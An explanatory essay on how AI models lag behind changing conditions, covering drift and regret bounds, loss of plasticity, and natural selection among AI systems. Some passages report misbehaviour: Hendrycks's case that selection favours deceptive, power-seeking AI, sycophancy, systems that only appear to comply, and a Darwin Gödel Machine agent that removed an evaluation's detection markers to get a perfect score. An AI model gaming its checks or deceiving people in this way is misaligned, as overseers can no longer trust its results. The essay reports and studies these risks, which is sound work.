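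An AI system can change the conditions it has to fit, whereas a bird's laying date hardly affects when the caterpillars appear. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies people. Once people know what it rewards, they change their behaviour to get a better result. Loan decisions can also alter the credit scores that later decisions depend on. More frequent updates might therefore speed up the change they are meant to follow.

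### When a lag becomes a failure

When an AI model lags behind changing conditions, it gives worse answers, but people may still use it for years. Unlike a population, it has no critical lag beyond which it dies out.

A critical rate therefore exists only once someone decides how much error to tolerate. If the limit is a mean squared error of 1, the frozen model with three-month-old data and six months between releases can follow a drift of up to 0.16 units a month. With three months between releases, it can follow 0.22. For a continual learner with the best step size, the limit is

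$$k_c = \frac{4}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{E_{max}}{3}\right)^{3/2}$$

where *E*max is the largest tolerable error. Doubling the tolerance raises the critical rate by a factor of 2.8, and halving the noise variance doubles it. A lawyer checking current law tolerates far less than someone drafting a birthday invitation, so the same model can be above its critical rate for one user and far below it for another.

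Developers can also retrain an outdated model on new data and close most of the gap between its behaviour and current conditions at once. Falling behind doesn't make it harder for a model to catch up, the way it does for a shrinking population.

### What no learner can avoid

The step-size formula applies to one simple learning rule, but other researchers have asked how well any learner could do. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) considers a gambler who chooses one of several slot machines each round and sees only that machine's payout. The machines' average payouts change over time. The gambler's regret is the expected winnings of someone who always knew which machine was best, minus the gambler's own expected winnings.

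To measure how much the environment changes, they take the largest change in any machine's average payout from each round to the next and add these up. If this total is *B*, then with *m* machines and *n* rounds, every strategy has a worst-case regret of at least

$$C\,(mB)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3}$$

where *C* is a constant. When payouts don't change, known strategies keep regret to the order of √*n*. Leaving out constants, that is 1,000 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for *n*^(2/3).

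The proof divides time into blocks and makes one randomly chosen machine slightly better in each. It takes about 100 plays to tell reliably that a machine pays 0.1 more on average. If each block lasts about 100 rounds, the gambler identifies the best machine only as the block ends, and then has to start again. Keeping more old observations reduces random error but makes the estimates more outdated. Besbes and colleagues call this a tension between remembering and forgetting.

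Under a steady trend, *B* grows in proportion to *n*, so the bound on average regret per round does not shrink, however long the gambler plays. This resembles the steady lag of a population behind a moving optimum. If the environment changes eight times as fast, the bound on average regret doubles.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, reach the same conclusion for a learner that adjusts a continuous quantity. If total change grows in proportion to time, no method can reduce the average loss to zero. These results describe the worst case, in which conditions change in the way that most harms the learner's performance. A learner that can predict how conditions will change may do better, as a regulator with good forecasts would.

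### Networks that stop learning

These results assume that the learner's ability to learn stays the same, but neural networks can lose it. Machine-learning researchers call this loss of plasticity, though biologists use "plasticity" in a different sense. The 2023 preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* trained networks on thousands of successive tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and found that the loss could be severe. In the version published in 2024, Dohare and colleagues report that deep networks trained with standard methods gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

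More recent work finds the same problem in small language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a series of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Plasticity also declined when the mix of languages stayed the same. The paper predicts that large language models will eventually lose plasticity too, but the largest models today are far bigger than those tested.

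Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, link loss of plasticity to an error surface that becomes almost flat in many directions before a network fails to learn a new task. Gradient descent then has little slope to follow. A population is similarly limited when it has too little genetic variance in the direction it needs to evolve.

In the step-size model, loss of plasticity would act like a shrinking step size η. The learner in the table lags by 0.14 at its best step size. If its effective step size fell to 0.01, it would lag by 1.0 under the same rate of environmental change. That rate could therefore stay below a continual learner's critical rate for a long time and then exceed it without increasing, because the critical rate had fallen. Developers can avoid this by training a new network from scratch, and they then have to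 choose which models to keep.

### Natural selection or domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the choice among AI systems will increasingly resemble natural selection. Companies adapt AI systems to different uses, so the systems vary. Successful designs get copied, and competition puts the others out of use. He expects this to favour deceptive and power-seeking systems. For instance, a company might give its system more ways to succeed by replacing the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Evolution depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks thinks that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

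Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but compare AI evolution to the domestication of animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, often favouring docile ones, and even intense competition among breeders need not produce aggressive dogs. AI developers also copy improvements from each other and redesign systems in large steps, which makes lines of descent less distinct and weakens selection between them. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make highly capable AI systems dangerous if they reproduced on their own without human supervision.

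The dispute continued in 2026. In April, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They propose controls on replication, according to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In the title of a July reply, Boudry called such AI "not yet a Darwinian threat", according to prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people will decide, at least at first, which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Both sides can accept this as a description of the present, but they disagree about how long it will last and whether competition will make people choose badly.

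*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what might keep AI systems helpful. In the model, copies of an AI system sometimes fail together because they share weights and infrastructure, and people then decide which systems to restore. If people mostly restore those that have helped them, selection can favour helpfulness even though helping uses resources. This advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems helped, or if the systems can restore themselves. Strong penalties combined with imperfect tests can favour systems that merely appear to comply, much as pesticides favour resistant pests.

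In the model, enforced helpfulness also erodes after the restrictions end. A lag in adapting isn't always harmful, because slowly adapting systems would stay honest for longer if competition began to reward deception. This follows from the model's logic, but nobody has yet measured it in deployed systems.

People can also select for the wrong thing without meaning to. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), there is no reason to expect AI systems to become selfish, because people select them for being useful. The paper predicts that they will instead become sycophantic and confirm users' unrealistic beliefs. A user can reward a pleasing answer immediately but may discover only months later that it was bad advice.

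### Feedback that arrives too late

Late feedback is a particular problem for long tasks. The market could select for AI systems that run year-long projects well, since customers will keep the ones that succeed, but customers must wait a year to see which ones do. METR's measurements show that AI systems are improving at longer tasks, but METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. A model may finish sooner, and evaluators can often score the result at once. The measurements therefore don't show that selection works when the outcome takes a year to appear.

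If the result of a project depends mainly on the strategy chosen at the start, a success shows which strategy was right at that time. The project's length therefore adds to the age of the data. The next table applies the frozen-model formula to a model with six months between releases and data that would otherwise be three months old.

| Time until the outcome is known | Error with fast drift (0.1 a month) | Error with slow drift (0.01 a month) |
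|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| 1 month | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| 6 months | 1.47 | 0.015 |
| 12 months | 3.27 | 0.033 |

Waiting a year for the outcome increases the error more than eightfold when conditions change quickly, and selection then favours strategies that used to work. Even the longest delay does little harm if change is slow. Checking one's work or breaking a problem into parts will probably remain useful for years, whereas a marketing plan may stop working within months. Selection on long projects could therefore still produce the lasting skills.

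Short release cycles help much less when developers learn outcomes after a long delay. Shortening the time between releases from six months to three cuts the error by 46% without a delay, but by only 17% with a twelve-month delay. A model that started a year-long project would also have been replaced twice by the time its developer learned the result. Hendrycks's point about fast generations has the same limit, because a million generations within a year cannot respond to an outcome nobody knows until the year is over.

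The closest theoretical support for this argument is Sahu and colleagues' result on momentum, which shows how outdated information forces a lag. But they studied averaged gradients in simple problems, not the outcomes of long projects. How much late feedback limits real AI systems is an open question.

Developers can avoid the delay by rewarding intermediate steps, provided these predict the final result. A second paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, examines what happens when the steps don't predict it. In its model, AI agents generate variants of themselves, and an evaluator picks the best. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour faster. In the main example, if the target lies halfway between the old and new optimum, the agents keep about a quarter of their original loss however long they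 search. A test that was accurate two years ago could set such a target.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of agents that rewrite their own code. One agent actually got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use.

Some long tasks avoid both problems. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, then took 17 hours to check their proposed solution with a proof-checking program. The correct answer to a mathematical problem doesn't change over time, and the agents could check theirs without waiting for real-world results.

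### Many copies, little variation

A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model and learn from all of them. This reduces noise, but it can't make a year-long project finish sooner. If the best behaviour drifts by 0.1 units a month and no one can predict the drift, relying on information that is twelve months old leaves a squared error of at least 1.44, even with an unlimited number of copies.

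The copies are also less informative than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies reduce noise only about as much as ten independent systems would. If all the copies choose the same strategy, developers have no variation to select from. Shared weights don't rule out variation, since the mathematics agents could explore different approaches. But these differences don't carry over to the next model unless developers record them and train on them.

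Lo and Zhao's second paper shows how much a lack of variation can matter. The table shows how many generations the population needs to remove 99% of the loss after a single change in conditions, when one individual in 10,000 already has the best behaviour.

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, and learning that descendants inherit | 22 |
| The same, plus a search with one new variant per generation | 6.2 |
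| The same search with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Selection alone is slow mainly because the best behaviour starts out rare. By their formula, making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, and if no individual has it, selection cannot produce it. With inherited learning, the speed of improvement doesn't depend on how common the best behaviour is at the start, because individuals can improve without being replaced by a better line.

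Training on recorded results works like the inherited learning in this model, so AI systems can adapt much faster than selection among finished systems would allow. But the model's learners always move towards the new optimum. Developers can train AI systems to do the same only if they have timely information about that optimum. If the information comes from year-long projects, they face the same delay.

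Copies of one model also have the same weaknesses, so a change that makes one fail is likely to affect most of the others. A developer could guard against this by keeping several differently trained models in use. They would serve as standing variation, although some would do worse than others under current conditions.
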